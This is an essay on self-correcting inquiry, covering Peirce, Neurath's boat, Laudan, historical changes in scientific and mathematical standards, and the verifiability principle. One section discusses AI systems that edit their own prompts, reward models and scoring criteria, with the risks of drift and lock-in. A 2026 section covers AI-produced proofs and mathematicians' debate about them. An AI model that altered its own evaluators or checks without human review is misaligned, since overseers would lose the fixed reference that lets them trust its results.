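# Self-correcting inquiry and AI systems that revise their own standards of reasoning

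## What does it mean for inquiry to correct its own standards?

Inquiry is the attempt to settle a question by looking for evidence and reasons. Anyone who inquires relies on standards of reasoning, which are rules or criteria for judging whether an argument, a method or an answer is good. Two examples are "believe a result once a second laboratory has obtained it" and "reject a theory that contradicts itself". Standards can be mistaken, just as beliefs can. But an inquirer who suspects that a standard is mistaken has only their present standards to use in examining it and choosing a better one.

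A method is self-correcting if continuing to use it tends to expose and remove the errors it has made. For example, a surveyor who misreads one angle of a triangular field will find that the three angles do not add up to 180 degrees, and will measure again. It is harder to see how a method could correct its own standards, since the inquirer may be using the faulty standard to look for faults. Philosophers worked on this problem long before computers existed. It is now also a practical problem for engineers, who have begun to build AI systems that help revise the criteria used to judge the systems' own work.

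### Peirce's four ways of settling belief

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described belief as a comfortable state and a habit that guides action, and doubt as an irritation that people struggle to end. He called this struggle "inquiry" and held that its sole object is to settle opinion. In his view, a firm belief satisfies people whether it is true or false, even though they may think they want a true opinion and not merely a firm one. He then described four ways people settle their opinions.

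Tenacity is the simplest of Peirce's methods for settling belief. A person picks an answer, repeats it, and avoids anything that might cast doubt on it. Peirce recalled a friend who begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. He saw no objection to someone living like this if they could manage it. Few people can, because they meet others who think differently, and it occurs to them that those opinions may be as good as their own.

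Under the method of authority, an institution settles what people believe. The state teaches one doctrine, keeps people ignorant of reasons to doubt it and punishes dissenters. Peirce thought this far more successful than tenacity, and he credited it with some of the most majestic works in history. Yet no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people will notice that other societies, past and present, have held different beliefs, and that they hold their own only because of an accident of upbringing.

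Under the a priori method, people converse freely and come to believe whatever seems "agreeable to reason". Plato found it agreeable to reason that the distances between the celestial spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Kepler preferred a scheme based on the regular solids. Under this method, people can choose between the two schemes only by inclination, so opinion changes with taste. Peirce's main example was metaphysics, which he thought had swung between material and spiritual doctrines from the earliest times.

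Science differs in that it looks for something that human thinking does not affect. Its basic hypothesis is that there are real things, independent of anyone's opinion, which affect the senses according to regular laws. Anyone with enough experience who reasons enough about it will therefore reach the same conclusion.

Peirce prefers science to tenacity, authority and the a priori method because only science lets a person go wrong by the method's own standard. A man who shuts himself off from contrary influences cannot practise tenacity wrongly, because the method requires only what he thinks it requires. A state that suppresses heresy clumsily still passes the method of authority's only test, which is what the state thinks. Followers of the a priori method think as they are inclined to think, so they cannot do it wrongly. A scientist, however, can start from observed facts and still reason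 from them by rules that investigation would not approve. The scientist has to apply the scientific method again to find out whether this has happened. The other three methods may all collapse under social pressure, but their users cannot discover by the method itself that they were using it badly.

Peirce considered the objection that science assumes real things exist, so using science to prove their existence would be circular. He replied that investigation at least never leads to the opposite conclusion, and that anyone troubled by two conflicting propositions already concedes that there is something to which a proposition should conform. He added that everybody uses the scientific method about a great many things, and that it has had great success in settling opinion. He offered these points to explain why he did not doubt the method, rather than to prove that it works. In later writings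 he went further and argued that induction corrects itself.

### The bog and the boat

If scientists must use their method to examine that method, they need something to rely on while they do so. Peirce compared science to walking on a bog, where the walker never reaches bedrock and can say only that "this ground seems to hold for the present". Kenneth Boyd, in *Levi’s Challenge and Peirce’s Theory/Practice Distinction*, discusses this passage alongside Peirce's account of how inquiry begins. Peirce held that people can start only from the state of mind they are actually in, which already includes many beliefs. He dismissed Descartes' programme of doubting everything as "paper" doubt, because real doubt comes from outside, usually as a surprise. Beliefs that nobody can doubt in one period may still become doubtful in another. Peirce's example was the biblical account of origins, which people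 could hardly help believing before the theory of evolution.

The better-known picture comes from Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and social scientist in the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted to rid knowledge of metaphysics. In *Protocol Sentences* (1932), Neurath disagreed with a fellow member, Rudolf Carnap, about records of observation such as "Otto saw a table at 3:15". Carnap held that such "protocol sentences" need no verification, which would give science a firm starting point. Neurath denied that science has one. He compared scientists to sailors "who must rebuild their ship on the open sea", with no dry dock where they could take it apart and rebuild it from the best materials. The missing dry dock stands for a stock of pure and certain sentences. Neurath was thinking of language as much as of belief. He held that some vague expressions always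 remain, and that reducing vagueness in one place may increase it in another. In a 1921 version, he wrote that when the sailors take away a beam they must put a new one in its place at once, using the rest of the ship as support. In this way they can gradually reshape the whole ship without ever starting afresh.

Even an observation report can go overboard. Neurath imagined a scholar, Kalon, who writes with both hands at once. With the left hand Kalon records that he saw only a table in the room, and with the right hand that he saw only a bird. Both reports cannot stay in one consistent system, and neither has a special status that protects it. Neurath then imagined a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and other factual sentences. People throw protocol sentences into it, and a bell rings when there is a contradiction. They must then either replace the offending sentence or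 rebuild the entire machine. The first response changes one belief, while the second changes the apparatus that sorts beliefs. (A rebuilding of the entire machine sits awkwardly with a ship that nobody can ever rebuild all at once.)

Peirce and Neurath agree that nobody starts from nothing, but they differ on what prompts a revision. For Peirce, inquirers revise their beliefs when experience casts doubt on them. Neurath locates the trigger in conflicts between sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* explains that he insisted statements can be compared only with statements, never with "reality". The scientific community then decides which sentence to give up, under norms it has set for itself. Nothing in this account guarantees that the revised body of sentences will be better than the old one.

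The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the boat famous. Sander Verhaegh's *Boarding Neurath's Boat* reports that Quine first used it in print in 1950, when he wrote that we can change our conceptual scheme "bit by bit, plank by plank". It also quotes a 1986 letter in which Quine denied that Neurath had appreciably influenced him. By 1950 Quine thought that logic, mathematics and the rest of science are tested against experience together, as one system, so when an observation contradicts the system, people can choose which part to revise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* adds that he put the philosopher and the scientist in the same boat, meaning that philosophers have no separate standpoint from which to certify the methods of science.

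Quine knew that this is circular. His respect for science rested partly on empiricism, the thesis that all information about the world comes through the senses, and he regarded empiricism as a finding of science. He accepted the circle because he thought there was no standpoint outside it. In *Word and Object* (1960), he wrote that there is "no such cosmic exile" and that the philosopher can only improve the system from within, by appeal to coherence and simplicity (quoted on the page *Willard V. Quine on Objectivity*). Coherence and simplicity are also standards, so they too are open to revision.

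Jure Zovko and Ivana Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in dock, never on the open sea. They may well be right about ships, but even if they aren't, their objection draws attention to an assumption behind the comparison, that the rest of the hull can carry the load while one part is missing. A person can temporarily give up a belief about copper and still reason well. It is much less clear that anyone could give up, even briefly, the rule for inferring "B" from "if A then B" and "A".

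### Four things an inquirer can revise

"Changing one's standards" can mean several things, and it helps to separate four levels at which an inquirer can make a revision:

- A belief is something the inquirer takes to be true, for instance that a certain remedy cures fever.
- A method is a procedure for deciding what to believe, such as comparing treated patients with untreated ones.
- An aim is what the inquiry is for: longer lives, perhaps, or less pain.
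- A rule of inference permits the step from some statements to another.

Suppose a physician judges that a remedy works if more than half of the patients who take it recover. In the first winter 30 of 40 patients recover, and she concludes that her remedy works. In the second winter only 15 of 40 recover, and she concludes that it does not. She has changed her belief while using the same standard. Then she looks up the patients who took nothing. In the first winter 32 of 40 of them recovered, and in the second, when the fever was much worse, only 5 of 40 did. The remedy apparently did nothing in the first winter and tripled the recovery rate in the second, so her method was wrong both times. She then changes her standard and compares treated patients with untreated ones from then on.

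She changed her method because it looked bad when judged by her rules of inference and her aim of bringing about recoveries that would not otherwise happen, both of which she kept. Revising an aim is different. If she came to think that relief from pain matters as much as recovery, no count of recoveries could show that she was right.

Beliefs and rules of inference are harder to separate than the list suggests. In one of Peirce's examples, an observer sees a spinning copper disk stop quickly between the poles of a magnet and infers that every copper disk will do the same. The "guiding principle" of this inference is that what is true of one piece of copper is true of another. Peirce remarked that the principle is much safer for copper than for brass, which makes it look like a belief about metals, and he allowed that almost any fact may serve as a guiding principle. But he set apart the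 principles that people must take for granted before they can ask whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It is hard to see how evidence such as hospital records could correct those principles.

When principles and particular judgements conflict and neither has automatic priority, many philosophers aim at reflective equilibrium, the state in which an inquirer has adjusted general principles and judgements about cases until they fit each other. Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of inference, and John Rawls named it and made it central to moral philosophy. For example, someone may believe that lying is always wrong and also judge that it is right to lie to a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding. She can qualify the principle or abandon the judgement, and she will probably choose whichever change does less damage to the rest of what she thinks. Like Neurath's sailors,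 who rebuild their ship at sea, she revises some of her beliefs while relying on others. But two people who start from different judgements may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree. The physician could count recoveries, and it is far from obvious what would play that part in a dispute about lying.

### Where an AI system's standards reside

An AI system has standards in the practical sense that something in or around it determines which outputs count as good. Its evaluator is the part that scores outputs and so determines what the system keeps. Standards can be found in several places, and systems can now change the standards in most of them.

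| Place | What it contains | Can a system alter it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training, including its unwritten tendencies to favour some arguments over others | Yes. Models train on data and rewards that they generate, and some update their weights during use |
| Prompt and memory | Instructions and notes that the model reads when it runs | Yes. Agents, which are models that act in a loop with tools, can edit them directly |
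| Written principles | A document on how the model should reason and behave | An agent with permission can edit a copy in its prompt. Where the principles have shaped the weights, changing the text has no effect without new training |
| Judge model or reward model | A model that scores outputs | Yes in research, usually while people audit the results |
| Scoring criteria and tests | Checklists for a judge, or programs that check an answer | Yes in research, usually while people audit the results |

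Most of this picture comes from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. In 318 of them, researchers try to improve the evaluator itself. Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria of improvement and has no fixed outside reference. Nearly all of the papers concern the bounded kind. Systems that rewrite their own evaluator without human review are rare in this literature, but the survey is a sample and cannot include work that AI companies have not published. Chen and colleagues also note that their classification takes a system's objective as given, so it cannot show whether the current criterion is still the right one. In terms of the four levels, it covers changes of method but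 not changes of aim.

They also find that training on self-generated data works where a system can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot. This is a problem for philosophy, which has no agreed test of correct answers. An AI system that does philosophy must therefore start from imperfect norms and use those same norms to judge every change it makes to them. The writer Wei Dai has long worried that people will build powerful AI systems before they understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is, how people should do it and what counts as progress in it.

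Such a system could go wrong through drift, a change in standards that is not an improvement, whether or not it looks like one from inside. The physician would drift if she began to count patients as recovered when they felt better, then when they said they were grateful, and approved each change by the standard she had reached the year before. The system could also go wrong through lock-in, where the process that produced an error can no longer correct it. The physician would be locked in if she decided that any patient who failed to recover could not have taken the remedy properly, because then no death could count as evidence against the remedy.

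A developer who freezes an AI system's evaluator stops it from drifting but also makes its existing errors permanent. If the system can revise the evaluator, those errors can be corrected, but the system has no fixed point from which to tell a correction from a further mistake. Developers can try to supply one by checking the evaluator against an anchor, a fixed outside reference such as human grades or executable tests. In philosophy, the available anchors are mostly the judgements of people whose own standards are in dispute.

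## How have science and mathematics changed their standards of method?

Scientists and mathematicians have often changed their standards for accepting results, and many wrote down their reasons. Four such changes, over about 350 years, show what people relied on while a standard was in dispute. In each case, able people defended the old standard, and some of their objections were good.

### Trusting the telescope

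Before 1609, astronomers' data came from naked-eye observation, aided by instruments for measuring angles. Followers of Aristotle had a reason to distrust the telescope, since they held that the senses are reliable in their natural working conditions, which did not include looking through lenses. It was also well known that lenses can distort.

In March 1610 Galileo announced that he had seen mountains on the Moon and four small bodies going round Jupiter, which nobody could check with the naked eye. He demonstrated his telescope to scholars in Bologna that April and failed to convince them. Martin Horky, who was there, wrote to Kepler that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but gave false images of the sky, where it made single stars look double. This was a fair complaint about an early telescope, and nobody yet had a good theory of how a pair of lenses forms an image.

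Galileo and his allies answered with checks that a defender of the naked eye could accept. Anyone could look at a distant ship through the telescope, then check what they had seen when it came into port. A flaw in the glass should put spots around every bright object, but the spots Galileo saw appeared only near Jupiter and moved regularly from night to night. Kepler borrowed a telescope and had each observer draw what he saw before looking at the others' drawings. By the spring of 1611, the Jesuit astronomers in Rome had confirmed most of the findings with their own telescopes, although their senior member, Christoph Clavius, still doubted that the Moon's surface was uneven. Kepler published a theory of the telescope that same year.

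After using the naked eye to check the telescope, astronomers used the telescope as a new standard to correct the naked eye. Galileo pointed out that the naked eye surrounds bright stars and planets with false rays and so makes them look too large. People could confirm this without a telescope, because Venus looks much smaller in daylight than against a dark sky.

### Guessing at unobservable causes

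In 1713 Newton added a passage to his *Principia* in which he declined to invent hypotheses about the cause of gravity. He wrote that whatever is not deduced from the phenomena has no place in experimental philosophy. Many of his eighteenth-century admirers turned this into a rule that scientists should generalise from what they observe and not guess at invisible fluids or particles. The rule was a sensible reaction to the followers of Descartes, who had explained nearly everything by whirlpools of invisible matter. An ingenious person can make many different invisible mechanisms fit the same facts.

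People who studied heat, electricity, light and the nerves could not explain much without unobservable causes. David Hartley explained sensation by vibrations in the nerves, and Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of tiny particles. When critics complained that they were breaking Newton's rule, both men defended the method of hypothesis, in which a scientist supposes a cause, works out what would follow from it and checks whether it does. Hartley compared this to breaking a cipher, where a key that makes sense of a long message is probably the right one.

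The best answer to the worry about rival mechanisms came from optics. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light in a competition at the Paris Academy of Sciences. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. William Whewell later argued that a hypothesis deserves belief when it correctly predicts facts of a kind that nobody had in mind when devising it. Whewell's standard again allowed hypotheses about unobservable causes, but they had to pass a stricter test than the Cartesians' hypotheses had met. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions mostly impressed the uninformed, since some other hypothesis might have predicted the same thing.

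### Blinding and randomising trials

A physician who has learned to compare treated patients with untreated ones can still misjudge a treatment. Her patients may feel better because they expect to, and she may unintentionally give the treatment to those who were more likely to recover anyway.

Investigators knew by the end of the eighteenth century that people could feel effects from a treatment because they expected to. In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin tested "animal magnetism", a supposed healing force, on blindfolded subjects. The subjects reacted when they wrongly believed that someone was magnetising them, and felt nothing when someone did it without their knowledge. In 1799 the English physician John Haygarth made wooden copies of fashionable metal rods that were supposed to draw out pain. Four of the five patients he treated with the copies reported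 relief. Even so, for more than a century most doctors went on judging remedies by their own experience of patients.

In the 1920s and 1930s the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that experimenters should assign treatments to plots of farmland at random, because they could then calculate how often chance alone would produce a given difference in yield. The British Medical Research Council used randomisation in a trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948. Austin Bradford Hill, also a statistician, used random numbers and sealed envelopes to assign 55 patients to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone. Within six months, 4 patients in the streptomycin group and 14 in the other group had died.

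Hill had a practical reason for randomizing as well as Fisher's. Earlier trials had often treated every second patient, so doctors could foresee which treatment came next and might choose whom to enrol accordingly. The Council also had too little streptomycin for everyone who needed it, which made an untreated group easier to justify. The trial was only partly blind because the untreated patients received no dummy injections, but the specialists who judged the X-rays did not know which patients had received the drug. Some clinicians objected that they could not use averages to decide how to treat an individual patient. That objection is still reasonable, but it doesn't show that a doctor's unaided impressions are a better guide.

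### Defining limits by arithmetic

The founders of calculus got correct answers by reasoning they could not defend. To find how fast x² grows, for example, we increase x by a small amount h. The growth divided by h is ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which simplifies to 2x + h. We then drop the h to get 2x. In 1734, George Berkeley mocked such vanishing increments as "the ghosts of departed quantities", objecting that h has to be nonzero when we divide by it and zero when we drop it.

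Mathematicians mostly carried on because the answers were right. They could also rely on pictures, such as a moving point or a curve crossing a line. By the early nineteenth century, however, they were working with infinite sums of waves, where pictures were a poor guide. In 1821 Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is also continuous, meaning roughly that its graph has no jumps. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel remarked that the theorem seemed to have exceptions. One is the series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …, whose sum climbs steadily and then jumps at x = π.

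Karl Weierstrass and his students settled on a definition that uses only numbers and inequalities. A function f(x) has the limit L as x approaches a if, for every positive number ε, there is a positive number δ such that f(x) differs from L by less than ε whenever x differs from a by less than δ but does not equal a. In Berkeley's example, 2x + h differs from 2x by exactly the size of h, so choosing δ equal to ε satisfies the definition, and h never has to be zero.

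In the nineteenth century, mathematicians came to require that proofs in analysis rest on precise definitions, and pictures could only suggest theorems. Bernard Bolzano had already argued in 1817 against deriving truths about numbers from geometry, and Richard Dedekind said he felt the lack of a proper foundation when he had to teach calculus in Zurich in 1858. Perhaps the most striking reason for the change came in 1872, when Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous curve with no tangent at any point, which hardly anyone would have thought possible from drawing curves. Almost all the old results survived, and mathematicians probably would not have accepted definitions that overturned them. In the 1960s, Abraham Robinson used modern logic to show that infinitely small quantities could be treated rigorously, so the old calculus had been wrong to use them without clear rules, but not to use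 them at all.

### Laudan's net and Barseghyan's law

In *Science and Values* (1984), the American philosopher of science Larry Laudan, who also criticised Peirce's claim that science corrects itself, proposed a general account of such changes. As *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) explains, Laudan read every rule of method as advice on how to reach a goal. "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses", for instance, is short for "if you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses". Whether the advice is good is then a factual question that scientists can investigate like any other.

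In Laudan's reticulated (net-like) model, theories, methods and aims all constrain one another, and scientists can revise any of them while temporarily holding one or both of the others fixed. Even aims are open to criticism, because scientists can use theories and methods to show that an aim cannot be achieved. Laudan's example is a person who aims to be in two places at once. He proposed the model to replace a hierarchy that he attributed to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. In that hierarchy, scientists settle disputes about facts by appeal to methods and disputes about methods by appeal to aims, while disputes about aims are a matter of taste.

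The medical trials fit this model easily. Researchers changed their method after learning a fact about expectation, but their aim of finding out which treatments work stayed the same. The telescope fits about as well. In the return of hypotheses, one of Laudan's own examples, the aim itself changed. Scientists had professed to want only what they could derive from observation, while their best work depended on unobservable causes, and they eventually admitted that they were seeking probable knowledge of those causes. This change came more from a mismatch between professed and actual aims than from an unreachable aim. As Freedman notes, Laudan offered such a mismatch as a second ground for criticism in 1984, but it almost disappears from his later writings. The case of limits also fits, provided that "theories" can include theorems.

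Laudan's model describes how a revision can be reasonable, but it may be too easy to satisfy because it fits everything. It even fits the physician who drifted into counting grateful patients as recovered, since she kept her aim, at least in name. A person could follow the model with a false theory about what gratitude indicates.

Hakob Barseghyan, a historian and philosopher of science, proposed a tighter rule, which he called the law of method employment. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a textbook chapter, defines a community's method as its implicit expectations of any new theory. Under the law, a community starts to employ a method only when that method is deducible from other methods it employs and theories it accepts at the time. The chapter illustrates this with an invented sleeping pill. At first, researchers give the pill to insomniacs and ask whether they sleep better. Once the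 community accepts that diet or stress might explain the improvement, it expects an untreated control group. After it accepts the placebo effect, it expects the control group to get sugar pills. When it learns that researchers can reveal which pills are real through subtle cues, it expects a double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor the people handing out the pills know who is getting the real ones.

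Real changes of method are less straightforward than the sleeping pill example. Suppose doctors accept that expectation can relieve symptoms, and already require a trial to rule out known rival causes. It follows that a trial must rule out expectation, but not that it should use sugar pills, still less random numbers in sealed envelopes. Doctors can deduce the requirement, but somebody still has to invent a way of meeting it. Similarly, mathematicians working on limits could infer that pictures were unsafe, but the inequalities with ε and δ were one of several possible inventions, as Robinson's work later showed. The law also doesn't predict when a method will be adopted, because "only when" gives a necessary condition and not a sufficient one. Routine blinding came about a century and a half after Haygarth's wooden rods, and the law is compatible with that delay but doesn't explain it.

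The Newtonian ban on hypotheses is a harder test. According to *The Laws of Scientific Change*, scientists tolerate unobservable causes because they have accepted, tacitly or openly, since the early eighteenth century that some deeper mechanism produces the observable world. But many of them officially rejected hypotheses at that time. Since the chapter identifies a method with implicit expectations, its defenders can say that scientists professed the ban but never really applied it. They may be right, as gravity itself was hard to observe. But this defense makes the law difficult to refute, because a historian can dismiss a rule that conflicts with it as one scientists only professed. The chapter acknowledges that most historians and philosophers of science doubt that any general theory of scientific change is possible.

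If the law holds and methods follow from accepted theories, then every method that depends on an empirical theory is open to change, because any empirical theory may turn out to be false. A community that accepts a false theory can also deduce a bad method from it.

### Is there a neutral rule?

Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) made many philosophers doubt that changes like these can count as improvements by any common measure. In Kuhn's account, scientists ordinarily work within a paradigm, a shared framework of theories, methods and model solutions. They use the paradigm to solve problems and do not test it. If persistent problems accumulate, the field may enter a crisis and then a revolution. Scientists may then have no rule, valid for all periods, for choosing between frameworks.

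The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* distinguishes stronger and weaker versions of this doubt. In the strongest version, supporters of rival paradigms often cannot even communicate, and each side's standards always favour its own paradigm. In a more moderate version, they understand each other well enough but have no principled method for weighing the different things they value. For example, Newton's physics solved more problems than Aristotle's, but not all the problems that Aristotle's had solved, so someone has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses.

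Kuhn himself replied that scientists in all periods share five values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. They apply and weigh these differently, so the values guide a choice but don't determine it. In an earlier book, from 1977, Laudan tried to supply a common measure by counting solved problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that problems are hard to count, since the "problem of the planets" could be one problem or eight. If each side counts in its own way, the count can't settle their dispute.

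The historical cases are evidence against the strongest version. Horky and Galileo understood each other, and both could see that the telescope worked on Earth. A doctor who trusted clinical experience could still see a problem when a blindfolded man reacted to a treatment he had not been given. In these disputes the new standard won partly by passing tests that its opponents already respected. The dispute between Whewell and Mill supports the moderate version. They agreed that the predictions had come true but disagreed about how much that counted as evidence. Scientists largely adopted Whewell's view, although no one had refuted Mill.

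A related objection to Laudan is that his position leads to relativism, the view that a standard is correct only relative to a community. Laudan was a naturalist about method, meaning he wanted to study it scientifically, without principles known in advance of experience. Harvey Siegel objected that facts can show that an aim is unreachable but not that people ought to give it up. Freedman partly defends Laudan, arguing that a naturalist can discover by studying science that scientists abandon unreachable aims, and can adopt that norm from them. But a norm adopted this way may hold only for the communities that have it. People also pursue world peace or true theories without any assurance that they can reach them, and we don't usually call them irrational. So when two traditions have conflicting norms, there is no independent standard for deciding which change of aims was rational.

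Freedman accepts this result and considers it harmless, because people within a tradition still share enough standards to tell good reasons from bad ones. They can also distinguish what somebody thinks is rational from what the community's standards support. They lose only an overall ranking of traditions whose norms conflict. That loss matters little to a scientist choosing a trial design, but it matters much more to somebody who wants to know whether a long series of revisions improved the standards or only changed them.

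### Mathematics in 2026

AI is now changing the standards of mathematics. For about a century, mathematicians have organised their subject around proof. Their careers depend on what kinds of theorems they can prove, and how many, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025). This custom made sense while it was hard to prove a major theorem without understanding a good deal of mathematics.

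On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets people or AI systems write arguments precisely enough for a computer to check every step. There is no readable paper, and Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the Lean community certified the proof the next day. Its members checked that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the stated theorem, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean's core. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician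 just solved math’s most famous problem*, they used several proof-checkers. Torres notes that these checks establish the theorem but do not explain the proof.

The argument over the value of such proofs had already begun. On 11 September, a week after AI had solved another of the field's biggest open problems, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could do harm. The solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching.

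In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, published in August, Tao (2026) tries to state what mathematicians want from problem solving and repeatedly revises his answer. "Solve as many problems as possible" would reward wrong proofs, so he adds verification. A verified proof may still be incomprehensible, so he adds clear exposition. But a text can be so polished that it hides which steps were hard, and readers learn a lot from seeing where an author struggled. He therefore adds that other mathematicians must digest and accept the result, and finally that it should enter the standard theory of its field. In the past these goals went together, so one could stand in for the rest. Tao expects this to stop being true when AI companies pursue one of them very hard.

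Some mathematicians reject the medallists' account of the goal. *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who want above all to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that, and those with the opposite priority. Gowers doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that ideas of understanding and of valid proof have always changed, and that mathematicians routinely build on theorems they have not fully understood. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding is the goal, but observes that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. He finds it strange to blame machines for being good at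 what those institutions rewarded.

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they enable people to think more clearly about mathematics, not by a quota of theorems. His argument is some evidence against the suspicion that mathematicians turned to understanding as a goal only because machines had started to succeed at proving theorems. Still, Doğan is right about the incentives. The profession said its aim was understanding but rewarded theorems, much as Newton's followers denounced hypotheses while using them.

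The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) has already changed its rules. It received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and lists 1,665 for 2027. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now limits authors to five submissions and requires a video in which an author explains each paper. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk. The two documents are somewhat at odds. The committee says that it still mainly evaluates the paper, and that the paper must contain every proof. Yet reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

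Mathematicians are changing their standard for a contribution, meaning the kind of work that deserves publication and credit. Their standard of correctness has hardly changed. Lean enforces the nineteenth-century requirement for explicit definitions and explicit steps, more strictly than any human referee. In Laudan's terms, mathematicians have learned a new fact, that a correct proof no longer guarantees that somebody has understood something, and they are revising their methods of assessment to suit an aim that many of them already had. Those on Gowers's spectrum who mainly want problems solved have less to revise.

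Tao would go further. He thinks a proof that no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. If mathematicians adopted that view, they would be changing what it takes to finish a proof, and a computer-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one could explain would be unfinished. Nguyen would presumably call the same proof finished but not yet digested, though he and Tao could agree on every line of the code.

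Understanding is also much harder to check than correctness. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that universities give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how somebody could have thought of an idea. He admits that these will never have an equivalent of Lean, which checks proofs by computer, but he thinks the question of whether it is clear where each new idea came from has an answer close enough to yes or no. The STOC committee relies on a talk instead, and describes its rules as experiments that it will keep or drop depending on how well they work. An author can rehearse a talk and may use AI to prepare it, so the committee will need a way to recognise understanding that doesn't depend only on a good video.

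## Has philosophy ever repaired its own methods?

Philosophers have several times found faults in methods that many of them trusted, even though they have seldom had anything like a clinical trial or a proof-checker to test which of their methods work. They used logic, clear examples and, more recently, surveys.

### A test for nonsense

In 1930 Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, gave the first explicit statement of the verifiability principle, which *Verifiability Principle* describes as a shared doctrine of the logical positivists, who took science as their model of knowledge. Its best-known English defender, A. J. Ayer, argued in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) that a sentence says something about the world only if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true. He exempted logic, mathematics and sentences that are true by definition, but considered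 everything else that failed the test nonsense, including most metaphysics. A philosopher who accepted this standard could dismiss a claim such as "the Absolute is lazy" as meaningless without having to refute it.

Critics asked whether the verification criterion meets its own standard. No observation seems to bear on it, and denying it is not a contradiction, so by its own standard it seems meaningless. Ayer replied in 1946 that he meant it as a definition, though not an arbitrary one. This reply avoids the objection, but a metaphysician can still reject the definition. To persuade her, Ayer had to show that the criterion at least sorts sentences correctly, counting scientific statements as meaningful and metaphysical claims about the Absolute as meaningless.

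A criterion that does this proved very hard to write. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) reviews the attempts. If a meaningful sentence is one that observations could prove, "all men are mortal" is meaningless, since no finite number of observations proves it. If it is one that observations could disprove, "there is at least one red swan" is meaningless. "Every liquid has a boiling point" fails both tests. In 1936 Ayer therefore proposed a weaker criterion, under which a sentence was meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entailed an observation that those premises did not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin noticed that Ayer had put no limit on the other premises. "The Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red" together entail "this is red", which the second premise does not entail alone, so "the Absolute is lazy" counts as meaningful.

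Ayer restricted the extra premises in his second edition, in 1946. A sentence is directly verifiable if it reports an observation, or if it entails a new observation when combined with observation reports. It is indirectly verifiable if it entails a new observation when combined with premises that are true by definition or have already passed one of these tests. The logician Alonzo Church showed in a review that this version also counts every sentence as verifiable. He needed only three observation reports that do not entail one another, say "the kettle is hot", "the lamp is on" and "the cat is asleep". From these he could build a sentence such as "Either the kettle is not hot and the lamp is on, or the cat is asleep and the Absolute is not lazy."

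1. Add "the kettle is hot". This rules out the first half of the sentence, so the second half holds and the cat is asleep. The kettle report does not entail that by itself, so the compound sentence is directly verifiable.
2. Now add "the Absolute is lazy" to the compound sentence instead. This rules out the second half, so the lamp is on. If the compound does not entail that by itself, "the Absolute is lazy" is indirectly verifiable.
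3. If the compound does entail by itself that the lamp is on, then so does its second half. In that case "the Absolute is not lazy", combined with "the cat is asleep", entails a new observation and is directly verifiable. A sentence is meaningful if its denial is, so "the Absolute is lazy" is meaningful again.

Any other sentence could take the place of the one about the Absolute, so Ayer's criterion excluded nothing.

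Carl Hempel, himself a leading positivist, found a simpler problem. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails an observation, so it passes the test, but it can hardly be true or false as a whole unless "the Absolute is lazy" is also true or false. By 1951 Hempel had given up looking for a line between meaningful and meaningless sentences. He thought only whole systems of theory have empirical significance, and to different degrees, depending on such things as how precisely they are stated and how much they predict.

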